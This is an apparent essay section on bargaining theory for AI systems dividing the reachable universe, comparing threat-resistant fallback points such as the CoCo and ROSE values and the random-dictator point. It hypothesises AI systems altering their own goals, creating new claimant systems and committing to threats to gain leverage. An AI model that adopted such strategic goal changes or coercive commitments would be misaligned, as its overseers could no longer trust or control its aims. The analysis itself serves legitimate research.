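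### The cost of starting late

A head start matters much less under the absence baseline, because B's solo payoff falls only by what B would lose through its own delay. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that humanity loses about one part in five billion of what it could reach for each year of delay. His later paper gives similar figures: each year, the radius of the region we can affect shrinks by about one light year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach.

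Suppose A can launch its probes today and B can launch in a year. If A would get 100 units alone, B would get 0.00000002 fewer alone. These solo payoffs add up to more than 100, so the share formula now splits a loss equally, as it did for claims on an estate. A gets half the difference, or 0.00000001 units, more than an even split. A head start of a million years would be worth only about 0.01 units. Under first possession with equal speeds, a lead of one second was worth 50 units more than an even split.

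These estimates assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that there is some evidence against this model, and that the limits might differ if it is wrong.

Extra productive capacity may not add much to a patient party's solo payoff either. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that even colonising the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a star-spanning civilisation. If A could reach that stage alone, it would eventually get nearly everything, whether it began with one factory or a thousand. The half unit in the first table therefore applies mainly to bargains over a period too short for a party to build what it lacks.

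A permanent limit on speed matters much more. Sandberg calculates that the distance a probe can reach is roughly proportional to its speed if it can keep stopping to accelerate again. Suppose A's probes travel at almost the speed of light, while B's can never exceed 0.8c. Without A, B could then reach about 51% (0.8³) of the volume that A could reach without B. If both gave up the same amount from their baselines, A would get about 74 units and B about 26.

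So far we have assumed that B is patient. If it isn't, a head start can matter even when B could eventually reach everything. Suppose B values its payoff 5% less for each year it has to wait, and we set both utility scales so that having the whole universe from today is worth 100. Starting a year late lowers B's solo payoff to 95. A's share rises to (100 + 100 − 95)/2, or 52.5, leaving 47.5 for B. With a ten-year delay, the split would be about 70/30. A's impatience makes no difference because A can start at once.

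A system this impatient would have little interest in distant galaxies, since a payoff a century away would be worth less than 1% of the same payoff today. It would bargain mainly over nearby resources, where productive capacity matters more. A and B may have good reason to be more patient. Sandberg cites an earlier argument that most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

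### Raising a baseline in advance

A party can improve its no-interaction baseline before the talks without acquiring a weapon. It can do this by changing what it wants.

Suppose A can use only 40 units for its goal, while B can use all 100. If both lose the same amount relative to their solo payoffs, A gets 20 units and B gets 80. Now suppose A adds a second goal before the talks, one that can use the other 60 units but comes into play only once the original goal has all it needs. A's solo payoff rises to 100 and it gets 50 units, so its original goal gets the full 40. Unlike the misreported goals discussed earlier, A's second goal is real, and a perfect inspection of A's goals would confirm it.

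Dividing unclaimed space equally removes this incentive, because A would get 50 units whatever it wanted. The lottery creates a different incentive. In the earlier example, B could raise its share from about 37 units to 50 by adopting a linear utility function. The parties could agree to bargain using the goals they had at some earlier date, but they would need reliable records of those goals. One of them might also have changed its goals for a good reason, such as discovering a mistake.

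A party can also create new claimants. Counting parties by their goals prevents A from gaining by making exact copies of itself, but A could build a system C that wants only proofs in geometry. C's goal is different from A's, yet A values everything C would do. If A, B and C divide unclaimed space equally, A and C get two thirds of it. With nine such systems, A's side would get ten elevenths. B could respond by creating specialised systems of its own, and the two sides might return to an even split after using up resources.

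At the threat point, creating a new claimant, C, doesn't help A unless C can harm B or produce something that A couldn't. Under the absence baseline, the result depends on what it means to remove A. If A had never existed, C wouldn't exist either, so B could deny that C has a solo payoff. But if A only vanishes today, C could claim the whole universe. The parties could refuse to recognise any claimant created after a certain date, but this would also exclude newcomers who weren't created to influence the bargain.

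### Whether abilities should count

Both no-interaction baselines let a party benefit from being more productive. Rawls objected to this kind of advantage because people do nothing to earn their natural talents. In a passage that Lehning quotes, he wrote that there is no more reason to let natural assets settle the distribution of income and wealth than to let historical and social fortune settle it. He wanted people to treat the distribution of talents as a common asset, so that the fortunate could gain from it only on terms that also improved the position of those who had lost out.

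Gauthier agreed that nobody deserves their natural abilities, but he did not think this ruled out counting them. He held that having them is not contrary to desert either. A person's abilities determine what she could get alone, and Gauthier asked how any principle could divide the benefits of interaction impartially without taking that into account. He thought treating talents as a common asset would require the talented to give everyone else a free ride.

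Lehning thinks this misrepresents Rawls, who wanted both sides to benefit and denied that society should force talented people to work for others. Rawls also saw no point in asking what people would get alone, because everyone is born into an existing society. Lehning believes that differences in ability are a matter of luck, so nobody can claim full compensation for them.

Even someone who wants talent to count may not want to measure it by a solo payoff. Lehning reports Cohen's remark that in a world of isolated people, nobody would watch Wayne Gretzky play ice hockey, so he would live by picking fruit, just as Cohen would. Gretzky's solo payoff would therefore not reflect his skill at hockey. Likewise, an AI system's unusual skill at settling disputes between others would not raise its solo payoff. The system and its partner would share equally any surplus that this skill created.

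Gauthier also excluded one ability, bargaining skill, from the bargain by imagining that an ideally rational representative would negotiate for each person. Lehning considers this exception ad hoc, although Gauthier told him the aim was to distinguish bargaining skill from productive abilities. The distinction might be hard to apply to AI systems, since an ability to predict other agents could help in both production and negotiation.

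It is also unclear what would count as a natural ability in an AI system, because a developer's choices shape nearly all of its abilities. Gauthier wanted to correct for some social advantages. For example, if a society encourages men to develop abilities that it represses in women, he would base benefits on what each person would have contributed with similar opportunities and encouragement. If training an AI system resembles natural endowment, A can keep the advantage of a larger training budget, but if it resembles upbringing, B can ask for credit for what it could have done with the same budget. For example, if A would get 40 alone, B would get 20 alone, and they would get 100 together, an equal split of the gain from cooperating gives A 60. If equal training would have raised B's solo payoff to 40, B could argue for an even split of the total.

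### Agreements made before anyone knows who is stronger

Parties can also limit the influence of prior power by making an agreement before they know how strong each will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them AI will make dominant. In its example, the winner of a race would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. If they were equally likely to win, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of racing, but an even split would give each country 5,000.

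Both sides would prefer an even split to the race as long as each had a chance of winning between about 8% and 92%. But the surplus from an agreement (what is left after each side gets just enough to accept) shrinks as the odds become more uneven. It is 98% of the total at even odds, about 60% if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and about 9% if one side has a 99% chance.

Forethought argues that waiting reduces the surplus on average. The current odds already reflect what both sides know, so neither can expect them to move in a particular direction. But a move away from even odds shrinks the surplus more than an equal move towards them would increase it. If the surplus will be split in fixed proportions, the trailing side prefers to settle early, while the leader has some reason to wait. The trailing side can still offer the leader a larger share to settle now, drawn from the surplus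 that delay would destroy.

An even split may be acceptable to both sides without being the split they would agree on. If they used Nash's rule with the race as the fallback, a country with an 80% chance of winning would get about 78% of the resources, and one with a 90% chance would get about 88%. The agreement protects the loser from ending up with almost nothing, but the shares still roughly follow the odds. The split is close to even only if the parties agree while their chances are similar.

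The benefit also depends on both sides disliking risk. If A wants as many proofs as possible and its utility is linear, an 80% chance of winning is worth about 80% of the resources to it. If B's utility is also linear, the two gain nothing from an agreement unless the race would waste resources. Threats could also affect an early agreement, since one party might already be able to do the other serious harm while the odds of winning were still even.

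Enforcement is also a problem. Once one side is confident it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break the agreement, and neither side can appeal to a higher authority. Forethought suggests the two powers could grow in step, so no single violation would be decisive, or AI systems could enforce the terms even against the side that built them. The powers could also start with an agreement covering only the resources they expect to use within 20 years. But they would know more about who was stronger when they negotiated the next one, and each would have a reason to race for a better position before the first expired.

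## Other fallback points designed to resist threats

A no-interaction baseline keeps threats out of a bargain by ignoring what the parties could do to each other. Other methods take those actions into account and try to limit what a party can gain by threatening them. We can compare these methods on the first invented example, in which A and B would each get 0 without interacting and can produce 100 together. A has a weapon that would lower B's payoff by 60 and A's own by 10. Nash's threat point gives A 75 here, while both no-interaction baselines give it 50.

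Some of these methods also depend on which actions each party can take. Suppose the 100 comes from a joint project that goes ahead only if both parties join, and each receives half of the output. Each can keep its half or hand it over, and they can pay each other as part of a deal.

### The CoCo value

The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive, comes from splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both parties receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half of its lead over the other, so one party's gain is the other's loss. Kalai and Kalai add the best result of the first part to the result of playing the second part as hard as possible:

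A's value = max (uA + uB)/2 + minmax (uA − uB)/2

The second term is half of the largest lead that A can guarantee itself, whatever B does.

Their example has two hot-dog sellers, who can each set up at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting independently, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, they would make $680 in total, an average of $340 each. In the competitive part, both choose the beach, where the first makes $200 more than the second. The first therefore gets half of that difference, $100, on top of the average, for $440, and the second gets $100 less than the average, for $240.

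Neither seller does anything in the competitive part that it would not have done anyway, but A does in the weapon example. The cooperative part is still worth 50 to each party. In the competitive part, A fires its weapon because that puts it 50 ahead of B whether or not the project proceeds. This adds 25 to A's value and takes 25 from B's, so the split is 75/25, the same as with Nash's threat point.

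In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) describe the competitive part as a hypothetical game in which each party shows how much it could outplay the other. Nobody plays this game, so A can improve its share by inventing worse harms without inflicting them. If the weapon could do damage of 600 instead of 60, A would get 345 and B would get −245.

Building weapons still uses up resources. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies parties who make irreversible investments in arms, which can improve their threat payoffs but leave less to share. As an invented example, suppose a weapon that does damage of 60 takes 12 units of resources to build and none to fire. If A alone builds one, the total falls from 100 to 88 and A's share rises from 50 to 68. If both build one, the total falls to 76 and each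 gets 38, which is 12 less than if neither had.

Only the CoCo value satisfies all five of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, so any other solution must violate at least one. Under these axioms, the parties' total must be as large as possible, and a party that is ahead in every outcome must get more than the other. Adding a constant to a party's payoffs must add the same constant to its value. Adding a strategy that only mixes two existing ones must change nothing, and a party must never lose by gaining a strategy.

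In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor proposes dropping the last axiom, which is close to the one Nash added in 1953. Diffractor's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If your car never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Gaining one makes you worse off, because your opponent can then demand that you swerve some of the time. Similarly, B might pay a lot to a rival that could only fire, but be unwilling to pay one that could hold its fire.

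Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing more options. Without the axiom, A might gain by hiding or destroying an option. For example, a driver in a game of chicken could throw away the steering wheel just before the game and then look much like a driver who never had one.

The CoCo value is also hard to extend to larger groups. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) shows that the five axioms and a mild axiom about dummy players cannot all hold for more than two players. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Neyman and Kohlberg (2017) give a value for any number of players, based on zero-sum games between each group and everyone outside it. Their value accounts for what players lose by harming others, but it still rewards the ability to do harm.

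### Falling back on an equilibrium

In the small game from Treutlein described earlier, a threat leaves its victim with less than it would get in the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions that neither player would change alone. Diffractor's first proposal is to use an equilibrium as the disagreement point. Each party's fallback action must be its best response to the other's, so a party can't choose an action only because it hurts the other. A would not fire after the talks failed, because it would lose 10 by firing. The fallback payoffs are therefore (0, 0) and the split is 50/50, however much damage the weapon could do.

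Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties follow a shared random signal and neither gains by ignoring it, as when drivers obey a traffic light. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which makes the set easier to work with. Computers can also find one quickly, while Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

The main difficulty, as before, is choosing among several equilibria. Suppose that if talks fail, A and B will both head for the same asteroid. If only one turns back, it gets 10 and the other gets 40. If both turn back, they get 20 each, and if neither does, they get −50 each. In one equilibrium only B turns back, and using that as the fallback point gives A 65 of the 100 in the bargain. In another only A turns back, and the bargain gives A 35. Tossing a coin to decide who turns back is a correlated equilibrium and would lead to an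 even split. But the other two are also correlated equilibria, so allowing a shared signal still leaves several to choose from.

An equilibrium fallback is also very sensitive to small changes in what a party wants. If firing lets A salvage equipment worth 11, A gains 1 overall instead of losing 10. Firing is then A's best response, the fallbacks are (1, −60), and A gets 80.5. If the salvage were worth slightly less than 10, A would get 50.

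One reader of Diffractor's post objected that the weapon might be a sensible fallback even when firing would hurt A. Updateless decision theory holds that an agent should choose the policy that does best overall and then follow it, even when it would rather do something else at the time. By this standard, A should judge a commitment to fire by its effect on the whole bargain. If B gives in, A gets 75 instead of 50. If talks fail equally often with or without the commitment, A does better on average by committing as long as they fail less than about 71% of the time. But B can argue similarly for a policy of never giving in, and if both follow their policies, A fires.

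The same reader pointed out that parties would have a reason to change their preferences before an equilibrium bargain. If a system came to slightly enjoy firing, carrying out its threat would become a best response. The reader did not think this objection was very strong, since the other methods may not encourage honesty about preferences either.

The reader also suggested setting the disagreement point at the breakdown baseline, which is whatever actually happens when talks fail. A and B would then have no reason to walk away from the result. But if they always reach agreement, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, so the reader proposed allowing for some failures and basing the disagreement point on those.

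With more than two parties, an equilibrium fallback can make a general agreement unstable. Treutlein gives an example with three players, A, B and C. In equilibrium, A and B each pursue their own goals, which happens to help C, and the three get 5, 5 and 15. An agreement that gives them 6, 6 and 17 would be better for all three. But A and B can make a separate deal that gives them 8 each and leaves C with 5. No possible agreement gives C at least 15 and also gives A and B enough to keep them from making a separate deal. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against the equilibrium fallback.

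Treutlein suggests setting each player's fallback at the best it could do if the others formed the groups worst for it, as long as no group passed up gains for its own members. This rules out threats that would hurt the group carrying them out, but it still lets A and B make their deal, so C's fallback drops from 15 to 5. With these fallbacks, if each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from every player, at least one stable agreement always exists that gives everyone at least their fallback.

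### The ROSE value

In September 2022, Diffractor introduced a more elaborate method called ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction"), which works by imagining that one party moves first. For two parties that can pay each other, it has four steps.

1. A commits to an action, and B can see it. B would normally reply with whatever is best for B. A instead pays B just enough to choose the reply that gives the largest total. A keeps the rest, so it chooses the action that leaves it with the most. Call this amount eA.
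2. B promises A that amount if they switch to the plan with the largest total overall, V. B then gets V − eA.
3. They repeat the first two steps with B moving first. B gets eB and A gets V − eB.
4. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets in the two cases.

In symbols, the amount that A can extract by moving first is:

eA = max over a of [ max over b of (uA + uB) − max over b of uB ]

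Here a is A's action and b is B's reply. A may also choose its action at random, in which case B knows the probabilities but not the result. The average in the last step gives A:

(V + eA − eB) / 2

This is the share formula from the start, with the amounts that each could extract in place of the fallbacks.

Suppose A joins the project and keeps its half. The total is 100 and B can get 50 by keeping its own half, so eA is 50. By symmetry eB is also 50, and each party gets 50. If A also fires, the total drops to 30 and the best B can do is −10, so A can extract only 40. Firing reduces what A would have to give B by 60, but it reduces the total by 70. A therefore does better without firing, and the weapon doesn't affect the split.

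Diffractor tests this property with what the post calls a destruction game. Each party gets a button that destroys some of the other's utility without reducing their own, and can press it alongside any other action. Diffractor explains in a comment that the buttons can have any finite strength, and that one party's can be much stronger than the other's. Adding these buttons never changes the ROSE value. If A destroys d of B's utility, the total and B's best payoff both fall by d, and A can extract as much as before. Under the CoCo value, a button that destroyed 60 of B's utility would raise A's share to 80.

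ROSE also avoids the sudden jump caused by an equilibrium fallback. If A earns 1 by firing, eA rises to 51 and eB falls to 49, so A gets 51, and B only has to make up for what A loses by not firing.

#### What Diffractor proves for two parties

Diffractor gives a short proof that ROSE is the only reasonable answer in a special case where one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose A's favourite action is worth 40 to A and 0 to B, while another action is worth 30 to A and 70 to B. Under ROSE, B pays A 10 to take the second action, which leaves A with 40 and B with 60.

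The argument starts with a game in which A has the second action and an extra button that gives A 40 and B 60. A can guarantee itself 40 and B can't be forced below 60, so they must get exactly that. Next, A gains the power to destroy as much utility as it likes. If threats should have no effect, the result stays the same. A then gains its favourite action. This also changes nothing, because A could already get the same result by pressing the button and destroying B's 60. Finally, A loses the button and the power to destroy. A should not get more than 40 after losing options, but its favourite action still guarantees 40, so A gets 40 and B gets 60.

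When both parties can act, Diffractor proves that the ROSE values add up to the largest possible total, that neither party gets less than it could guarantee itself, and that small changes in preferences have only small effects. Diffractor can extend the uniqueness proof to this case, but finds the axioms this requires too unintuitive to be satisfying. A version for larger groups averages over every order in which the parties could move.

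#### Less reward for helping

ROSE also gives a party less for being useful than the CoCo value does. In one of the games from Kalai and Kalai, the first player can do nothing, which leaves both with $0, or give up $1 so that the second player gets $3. Under the CoCo value, the second player pays the first $2, and each ends up $1 ahead. Under ROSE, the second player pays only $1, so the first player breaks even and the second keeps the whole gain of $2.

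The same thing happens if A has no weapon but can repair a fault that would cost B 60. The absence baseline gives A 80 because B's fallback is low. ROSE gives A 50 because the repair costs A nothing, so B doesn't have to pay for it. Under ROSE, no player can get more than the most it could have got without being paid. A system that is mainly good at helping others might have little reason to accept that limit.

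### Conditional threats

The destruction game covers only harm that A does regardless of B's reply. Suppose A can instead commit to firing unless B hands over its half of the output. B would end up with −10 if it kept its half, so its best reply is to hand that half over and get 0. A can now get all 100 by moving first. B can still get 50 by moving first, so A's ROSE value is (100 + 100 − 50)/2, or 75.

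This is as much as the CoCo value gives A, so in this case ROSE offers no protection. But it does limit what A can gain from a more powerful weapon. With damage of 600, A would get 345 under the CoCo value but still gets only 75 under ROSE, because B has only its half of the output to hand over. If B could also hand over savings from outside the project, the limit would be higher.

If B gains the same kind of conditional threat, each can extract everything by moving first, and the split returns to 50/50. Diffractor notes that in general, if both parties become good enough at conditional threats, each has a roughly equal chance of getting its way entirely.

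Conditional plans are a problem for equilibrium fallbacks too. If A plans to fire unless B hands over its half, B's best response is to hand it over. A then never has to fire, so it has no reason to change its plan. This is a Nash equilibrium in which A gets 100 and B gets 0, even though A would not want to fire if B refused. It exists alongside the peaceful equilibria, which lead to an even split.

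Conditional threats are hard to separate from legitimate offers, since a promise to pay B for one action also makes B's other actions worse by comparison. After an earlier attempt had failed, Diffractor reported in a later comment having found a method that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work. By December 2024, Diffractor had published posts on updateless decision theory and other topics, but not the new method.

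### Tossing a coin for everything

The random-dictator point is the pair of average payoffs the parties would get if a fair coin decided which of them chose the outcome. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) uses it as a disagreement point. If talks fail, the winner of the toss may choose any outcome the two could bring about together. If several are equally good for the winner, it must choose the one that is best for the loser, so it can't harm the loser out of spite.

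In the running example, A would take all 100 if it won the toss and get nothing if it lost, so it would get 50 on average. The weapon makes no difference, because A would have no reason to fire it if A won, and B would not choose to have A fire it if B won.

The random-dictator point differs from the absence baseline, although neither requires a party to compromise. The absence baseline combines A's payoff from a world without B with B's payoff from a world without A. If each would take the whole reachable universe, this gives (100, 100), which no agreement can match. The random-dictator point averages both parties' payoffs over the two possible outcomes, (100, 0) and (0, 100). This gives (50, 50), which the parties can always reach on average by tossing a coin.

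A dictator can also use the other party's labour and equipment, which it would lack if the other party did not exist. Suppose A would get 40 alone, B would get 20 alone, and they can produce 100 together. The absence baseline gives A 60. The random-dictator point gives A 50, because either party could order the other to join the project. B would have the same chance of winning the toss if it contributed nothing, so this method removes the effect of productive capacity as well as that of most threats. The parties would also have to decide who is included in the draw, as they would when dividing unclaimed space.

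#### From the coin toss to an agreement

The parties can often improve on the coin toss. Suppose A and B both have the square-root utility described earlier, so that for each of them the whole universe is worth 100, half is worth 70.7, and the coin toss is worth 50. Soileau's method is to rule out every agreement that gives either party less than the coin toss does, then imagine another coin toss over the agreements that remain. The winner can now take only 75 units, because the loser needs 25 to get a utility of 50. The second toss is therefore worth about 68.3 to each, and a third would be worth about 70.67. Soileau proves that repeating this always narrows the possibilities to a single point, which here is the even split.

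Nash's rule can leave a party worse off than a coin toss. Suppose B's ideal universe is full of creatures that also do some mathematics, which makes it worth 40 to A, while A's ideal universe is worth nothing to B. Each party's ideal is worth 100 to itself, both fallbacks are worth 0, and the parties can reach other outcomes only by lottery. Nash's rule selects a lottery with a 5/6 chance of B's ideal, which gives A 50 and B about 83.3. A fair coin toss between the two ideals would give A 70 and B 50. A does worse under Nash's rule than under the coin toss because A places some value on B's ideal.

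Diffractor shows that ROSE always gives both parties at least as much as the coin toss when they can't pay each other at a fixed rate. In the example with the two ideals, ROSE selects the coin toss. But ROSE can give several answers in such bargains, so Diffractor suggests a second round of bargaining over which to use. Since no answer is worse for either party than the coin toss, they could adopt the worst of these results as their new fallback and have less to argue about in each round. Diffractor has not proved that this works, and a stubborn party could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount that remains in dispute.

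Diffractor's version of the coin toss lets the loser walk away if the winner asks for too much. This protects a party that has something to fall back on, unless the other party can threaten to destroy it. Suppose a deal produces 100, and without one B could get 20 and A could get 0. A can take only 80 if it wins the toss, while B can take all 100 if it wins, so A averages 40 and B averages 60. If A can threaten to destroy what B has, B can no longer walk away with 20, and the averages return to 50 each. A gains nothing more by making B's fallback even worse, as long as it can't demand more than 100.

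The coin toss also needs someone to enforce it. Soileau assumes that a party can get the toss just by refusing to bargain. Two AI systems could agree to toss a coin for the universe, but the loser would have to hand over everything and might prefer to fight.

#### Refusing unfair offers

A bargainer may be able to discourage unfair demands without carrying out a threat every time. Diffractor draws on a procedure from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose B considers an even split of 100 fair and A demands 60. B can accept with a probability just under 5/6, so that A gets slightly less than 50 on average and gains nothing by demanding more than B thinks is fair. B still gets about 33 on average, whereas it would get nothing if it always refused.

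B has to account for A's other opportunities when it calculates the probability. The essay describes a buyer who can purchase only half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price. This limit does not discourage the buyer if another seller next door will make the same offer.

The ROSE value has a disagreement point of the same kind. Each party decides that its rival deserves only what the rival would get by moving second, and stops the rival from getting more. In the running example, the disagreement point already gives each party 50, so there is nothing left to divide. If each could extract everything by moving first, the disagreement point would give both 0, and they would then split the 100 equally. To use this disagreement point, a party must be willing to give up some of its own payoff to hold its rival back, but it doesn't need to enjoy harming the rival.

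### Comparing the methods

The table shows A's share of the 100 under each method. In the third column, A gains salvage by firing, which leaves it 1 better off. In the fourth, A fires unless B hands over its half of the output. The damage to B is 60 unless the table gives another figure.

| Method | Firing costs A 10 | Damage of 600 | Firing earns A 1 | Conditional threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 75 | 345 | 80.5 | 75 |
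| Equilibrium fallback | 50 | 50 | 80.5 | 50 to 100 |
| ROSE value | 50 | 50 | 51 | 75 |
| Random-dictator point | 50 | 50 | 65.25 | 50 |
| Absence or non-interference baseline | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The random-dictator figure in the third column is higher because A would fire for the salvage if it won the toss, leaving A with 101 and B with −60. Averaging this with the outcome if B won gives (50.5, 20). An agreement gives A its 50.5 plus half of what the agreement adds.

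The no-interaction baselines do best on this test because they leave out the weapon entirely. Their problems are elsewhere, as the next table shows.

| Method | Can the parties reach the fallback? | Is there one answer? | What do they need to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | Yes | Yes, for two parties who can pay each other | Payoffs from every pair of actions, including attacks |
| Equilibrium fallback | Yes | Usually not | The same payoffs, and which equilibrium to use |
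| ROSE value | Yes | Yes if they can pay each other, otherwise not always | Each party's best reply to every action |
| Random-dictator point | Yes | Yes, with Soileau's rule for ties | Each party's favourite outcome and its value to both |
| Absence baseline | Not if both want the whole reachable universe | Yes, once they agree on what absence means | What each would achieve in a world without the other |
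| Non-interference baseline | Yes | Only with a rule for unclaimed resources | What counts as interference, and what each would do without it |

The CoCo value and ROSE are easiest to apply when the parties can transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate, which may not be possible in a bargain over the whole universe. The random-dictator point doesn't require this, but its usefulness depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. With linear utility, it already uses all the resources, so the parties can improve on it only by finding an agreement that serves both goals.

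Private information is a problem for all of these methods. Kalai and Kalai extend the CoCo value to parties who know different things, but only when everyone can check the facts afterwards, as with forecasts of the weather or the market. Their extension does not cover how much someone enjoys owning a work of art, and an AI system's goals may be just as hard to check. Diffractor leaves open how to extend ROSE to private information and how to compute it efficiently for large groups.

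The random-dictator point gives the parties a better reason to be honest, at least if they really toss the coin, because a party that lied about its favourite outcome might win and get something it wanted less. But if the toss is only a fallback for further bargaining, A can gain by understating how much it values B's favourite outcome, because A then appears to need more from an agreement.

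## Whether the stronger party would accept a threat-free baseline

A threat-free baseline protects the weaker party only if the stronger one agrees to use it. Suppose A and B both want the same 100 units, and each unit is worth 1 to either party. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.8, and each party loses 10 from the fighting. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, and B expects 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10.

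If B proposes a 50/50 split on the grounds that each would do equally well without the other, A will refuse, because it expects to get 70 by fighting. War would leave B with 10 and waste the remaining 20, so both could gain by avoiding it. If they use the expected outcome of war as the baseline and split the 20 saved equally, A gets 80 and B gets 20.

### Threats and fights worth fighting

In the first weapon example, A would get 0 if talks failed and −10 if it then fired, so it would fire only if it had committed itself in advance. In the war example, A needs no such commitment. Suppose that without an agreement A and B could each settle 50 units in peace. A would still rather fight, because fighting is worth 70 to it, so B can't expect A to back down once the talks are over.

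The war payoffs even pass the earlier test for a threat-free disagreement point, which excludes only harm that a party would not do if there were no bargain to influence. A would attack even if bargaining were impossible, just as Rawls's drummer would still drum. A no-interaction baseline excludes fights that a party would profit from as well as threats.

Whether A's threat of war is a bluff depends on what A could get in peace. If A could settle 75 units without a fight, a war would leave it 5 units worse off, and its threat would not be believable unless it could commit to carrying it out. A rule for unclaimed space that favours A may therefore remove A's reason to attack.

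### The condition for acceptance

Let V be the total, p the probability that A wins, and cA and cB what the war costs each side. A will accept a share x only if it is at least pV − cA. B gets V − x, and will accept only if this is at least (1 − p)V − cB. Together, these conditions give:

pV − cA ≤ x ≤ pV + cB

In the example, A's share must be between 70 and 90. The width of this range equals the total cost of the war, so the range is narrow when that cost is low. A threat-free split is acceptable only if it falls inside the range. A will accept an even split only if its own cost of war is at least (p − ½)V, which is 30 here. If A's cost is only 10, it will accept an even split only if its chance of winning is 60% or less.

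The stronger party is most likely to accept the baseline when it is also better at expanding, because the baseline then gives it more. In an earlier example, A would use 100 units alone and B only 60, so equal losses gave A 70, which would make it indifferent between the agreement and the war. When B's probes could never exceed 0.8c, A got about 74 and would accept. If A were the one that could use only 60 units, it would get 30 and would accept only if the war cost it at least 50.

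Whether A would accept an even split also depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose both parties have the square-root utility from the earlier examples, and the war costs each 10 in utility. A again expects 70 from fighting, but a certain 50 units are now worth 70.7 to it, so it would prefer an even split to a war. It might still hold out for more, because Nash's rule would give it about 79 units with the war as the disagreement point.

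B could also increase A's losses from war. With linear utility again, suppose B uses up 5 of the 100 units on defences that raise those losses from 10 to 30. A now expects 0.8 × 95 − 30 = 46 from attacking, so it would accept half of the remaining 95, which is 47.5. B also gets 47.5, instead of 20. But the baseline was meant partly to remove the incentive to arm, and here A accepts it only because B has armed.

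Alternatively, B could commit to destroying 25 of the units if A attacks. A would then expect 0.8 × 75 − 10 = 50 from war, which is no better than an even split. Destroying the units would lower B's expected payoff from 10 to 5, so B would be using the kind of threat that the baseline is meant to exclude.

### Gauthier's case for refusing unfair terms

Gauthier did not always start from a peaceful baseline. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) measures each person's gains from what that person could expect without an agreement. In the war, this method lets A claim anything from 70 to 90 and B anything from 10 to 30. Equal relative concessions then give an 80/20 split, which A would accept.

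*Morals by Agreement* replaced this starting point with the proviso. It argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology. It also argues that rational people would accept the proviso as part of what Gauthier calls narrow compliance.

Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that a broadly compliant agent will join any arrangement that leaves it better off than no cooperation, while a narrowly compliant agent insists on at least a fair share. If everyone were broadly compliant, some people would benefit from demanding most of the gains. Such demands would fail if everyone were narrowly compliant, so nobody would have a reason to make them. The argument holds only if people have a reasonably good chance of recognising one another's dispositions, which AI systems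 might be able to do by inspecting each other.

If B is narrowly compliant and considers an even split fair, it will refuse A's demand for 80. A then fights and gets 70, which is still more than the 50 that B considers fair, so A has no good reason to moderate its demands. Narrow compliance restrains the other party only if refusal leaves that party with less than its fair share. This happens in one of Koons's games, where an agent who demands too much and finds nobody to cooperate with gets 0 instead of the 5 it would have got by cooperating fairly.

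Gauthier recognised part of this problem. His argument assumes that people are equally rational, and he says in *Morals by Agreement* that differences in technology undermine this assumption. He granted that a weaker party might have to accept unfair terms when the alternative was worse, but he did not count this as the voluntary compliance that morality requires.

An agreement based on acquiescence may not last. Suppose B accepts 20 units a year because A would win a war, but A's chance of winning later falls to 60%. A war over one year's units would then be worth 50 to A, so B could safely insist on an even split. To prevent this, A would have to keep spending to stay ahead. A and B could remove this weakness with a value handshake, in which they hand their resources to a successor that pursues a merged objective, with 80% of the weight on A's goal. B then couldn't withdraw when the balance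 of power changed. Gauthier's argument from instability is therefore weaker against a bargain that the parties can't undo.

### Excluding those who deal with the unfair

Narrow compliance also has a problem among equals. Koons credits Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman with showing that each person does better by leaving others to refuse unfair offers. In Koons's simplest illustration, two people get 2 each if both are narrowly compliant and 1 each if both are broadly compliant. If they differ, the broadly compliant one gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both end up broadly compliant, although both would prefer that they were both narrowly compliant.

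Koons's remedy is for narrowly compliant agents to also refuse to cooperate with free riders. They accept only fair terms, and only from partners who follow the same policy, including its ban on dealing with anyone who doesn't. In the revised game, each agent gets 3 if both adopt this policy and 2 if both are broadly compliant. If only one adopts it, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 1. Each loses by abandoning the policy while the other keeps it, but also by adopting it alone, so they still have to coordinate.

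The remedy needs at least three parties, because if A and B are the only contenders, B has nobody to recruit. With more contenders, even a strong party may want a general rule of non-interference, because it can't count on beating everyone. In a hypothetical case, five systems hold 20 units each. A has an 80% chance of beating any one of the others, each war costs it 10, and it loses everything it holds if defeated. Its chance of winning four wars in a row is 41%. Trying to conquer all four is worth about 11 to A after subtracting the expected cost of fighting, compared with the 20 it already has.

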